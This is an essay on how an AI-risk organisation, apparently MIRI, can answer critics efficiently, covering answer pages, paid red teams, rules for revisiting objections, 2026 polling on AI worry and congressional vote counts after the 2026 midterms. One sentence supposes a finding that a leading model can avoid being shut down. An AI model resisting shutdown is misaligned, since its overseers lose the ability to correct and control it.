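A standing answer page is the least time-consuming way to deal with objections that many people share. If each careful answer takes two days, two dozen answers take 48 working days, and after that, answering another critic with one of those questions takes only as long as sending a link. But nobody hears readers' rejoinders, such as the one Trötzmüller got about an AI without a body, and a form for new questions helps only if somebody reads the submissions.

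Dedicated communicators can hear critics' replies, and they leave researchers free to do research. But they may mistake a new objection for an old one. MIRI's early hiring made this more likely because it sought writers who already shared its perspective, and a communicator who thinks the critics are wrong has little reason to suspect that a familiar-sounding criticism is new. Sending a few puzzling objections to a researcher each month, and some to an outside specialist, would help.

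A paid red team is a group hired to find what is wrong with a plan. Suppose 20 people are about to spend a year on one, or about 40,000 hours, and two outsiders first spend three months looking for flaws, or about 1,000 hours. If there is a 10% chance that the plan is worthless, and the outsiders have a one in three chance of discovering this, they save

0.10 × 1/3 × 40,000 ≈ 1,333 hours

on average, which is more than they cost. If the plan might actually increase the danger, the case for paying them is stronger.

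People who hope for another contract may be reluctant to conclude that their employer's whole approach is wrong. Cremer reported a similar fear of offending funders. Paying a fixed fee in advance reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A red team drawn from the community may also share the assumptions it most needs to question. It might find a mistake in a plan to build superintelligence safely without asking whether anyone should build it.

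A group can save even more time by answering only objections that would change a decision. Before replying, its members ask what they would do differently if the critic were right. Karnofsky's habit of reading the summary of a long critique first served a similar purpose. An argument that the risk of extinction is 20% instead of 50% may well not need an answer, since the group would do much the same work either way.

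The rule can go wrong when several small objections add up. The plan described earlier helps only if the thinking behind it is more than 60% likely to be right. If the group is 80% sure of that thinking, five good objections that should each lower its confidence by five percentage points would bring it down to 55%, and the group should drop the plan. But no single objection would bring it below 60%, so if the group ignores each one because it would not change the decision, it keeps a plan that does more harm than good. The rule also does not account for onlookers, who may be misled by an objection that makes no difference to the group's own plans.

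Groups can deal with part of this problem by setting a fixed date for reopening old objections, perhaps every January. Members can then stop discussing an objection for most of the year without rejecting it for good, and consider all the small ones together in January. Old objections can also become stronger. One critic of MIRI's strategy complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program a self-improving AI, dismissed neural networks, and repeatedly played down the importance of computing power. If that is accurate, a critic who disputed those views 20 years ago deserved another hearing once large neural networks began to succeed.

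A year may be too long to wait when AI is changing quickly. Dwarkesh Patel's expectations about superintelligence changed a lot within 2026. So a group can also agree that certain events will reopen a question early, such as a finding by METR that a leading model can avoid being shut down.

### A public that already worries

For most of MIRI's history, a stranger who heard about extinction from AI was likely to think it was science fiction. Many Americans now worry about it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

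Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in the same month that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Different questions can produce different answers, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples. In every one, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In a Pew survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned.

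These results don't mean that most Americans agree with the community. The question about survival was whether AI "could potentially" threaten it, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably say they were concerned. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked what worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The polls do not measure how well people know the arguments either. If most of Field's machine learning experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, most worried voters have probably never come across it. The community may therefore have millions of uninformed supporters as well as uninformed critics. These supporters' concern could fade after a few quiet years, or lead them to support a measure that does little to reduce the risk of extinction.

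Many of them also want less than MIRI does. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. MIRI has to explain to people who already want a slowdown why slowing down would not be enough, rather than repeat why AI might be dangerous. The case that a slowdown is not enough is probably harder to make.

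Concern has also begun to divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. If doubt about AI risk becomes part of people's identity, as Hayhoe found with climate change, conservative doubters will be harder to persuade in a few years, which is a reason to answer them soon.

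### Critics with power over the outcome

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Hashim does not think AI decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures, but expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely. The AI industry's political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections, did badly and those favouring safety did well, so members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry.

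*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hashim, because voters can care about AI and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway. Gage also reports that two PACs critical of the AI industry targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Some of them may have lost for other reasons, though, since one party won so heavily.

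A small number of critics could stop a law. On the day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. President Trump could still veto the bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, that would take 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

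Spending 20 hours on each of those 40 people and on the president would take 820 hours, less than the 1,000 hours the community needed to recruit one uninformed critic in the earlier example. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of adults said they were not worried, which corresponds to more than 60 million people, too many to spend 20 hours on each. The comparison strongly favours engaging critics with power, although few researchers could get that much time with a senator.

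But powerful critics are not necessarily uninformed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, while even the leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Explaining orthogonality would not answer Trump's concern about China, because a person can share it while fully understanding why an AI might escape human control.

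MIRI has tried to answer that concern with a memo, updated in October 2026, that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in favour of international cooperation on AI. The statements show that China has expressed interest in cooperating, but governments don't always do what they say they will. Specialists on China and on treaty verification could probably do more to persuade a doubtful senator than an AI researcher could.

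Some critics with power over companies know the subject well too. Gage lists Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the largest donors to a network of industry PACs. The network's backers believe AI will bring abundance and that regulation would protect established companies and help China. Sending Brockman an introduction to AI risk would be pointless. If he can be persuaded at all, someone would have to find the crux of the disagreement, such as what evidence would convince him that OpenAI could not control its next model.

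Organisations also have to answer critics who might fund them. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked why a rational funder should support MIRI instead of other groups, and hoped for concrete answers. An employee replied in a personal capacity. An organisation that ignores such questions can lose money it needs for both research and persuasion.

Voters without special influence still matter because politicians pay attention to what large numbers of them want. A senator who supports a strict AI law in 2027 will want to know whether voters will still care about it in 2028, when the House and the presidency are up for election. Kennedy's rise also shows that a critic whom experts declined to debate can later run a government department. The community can't spend much time on each possible future minister, but it can make its answers easy for them to find.
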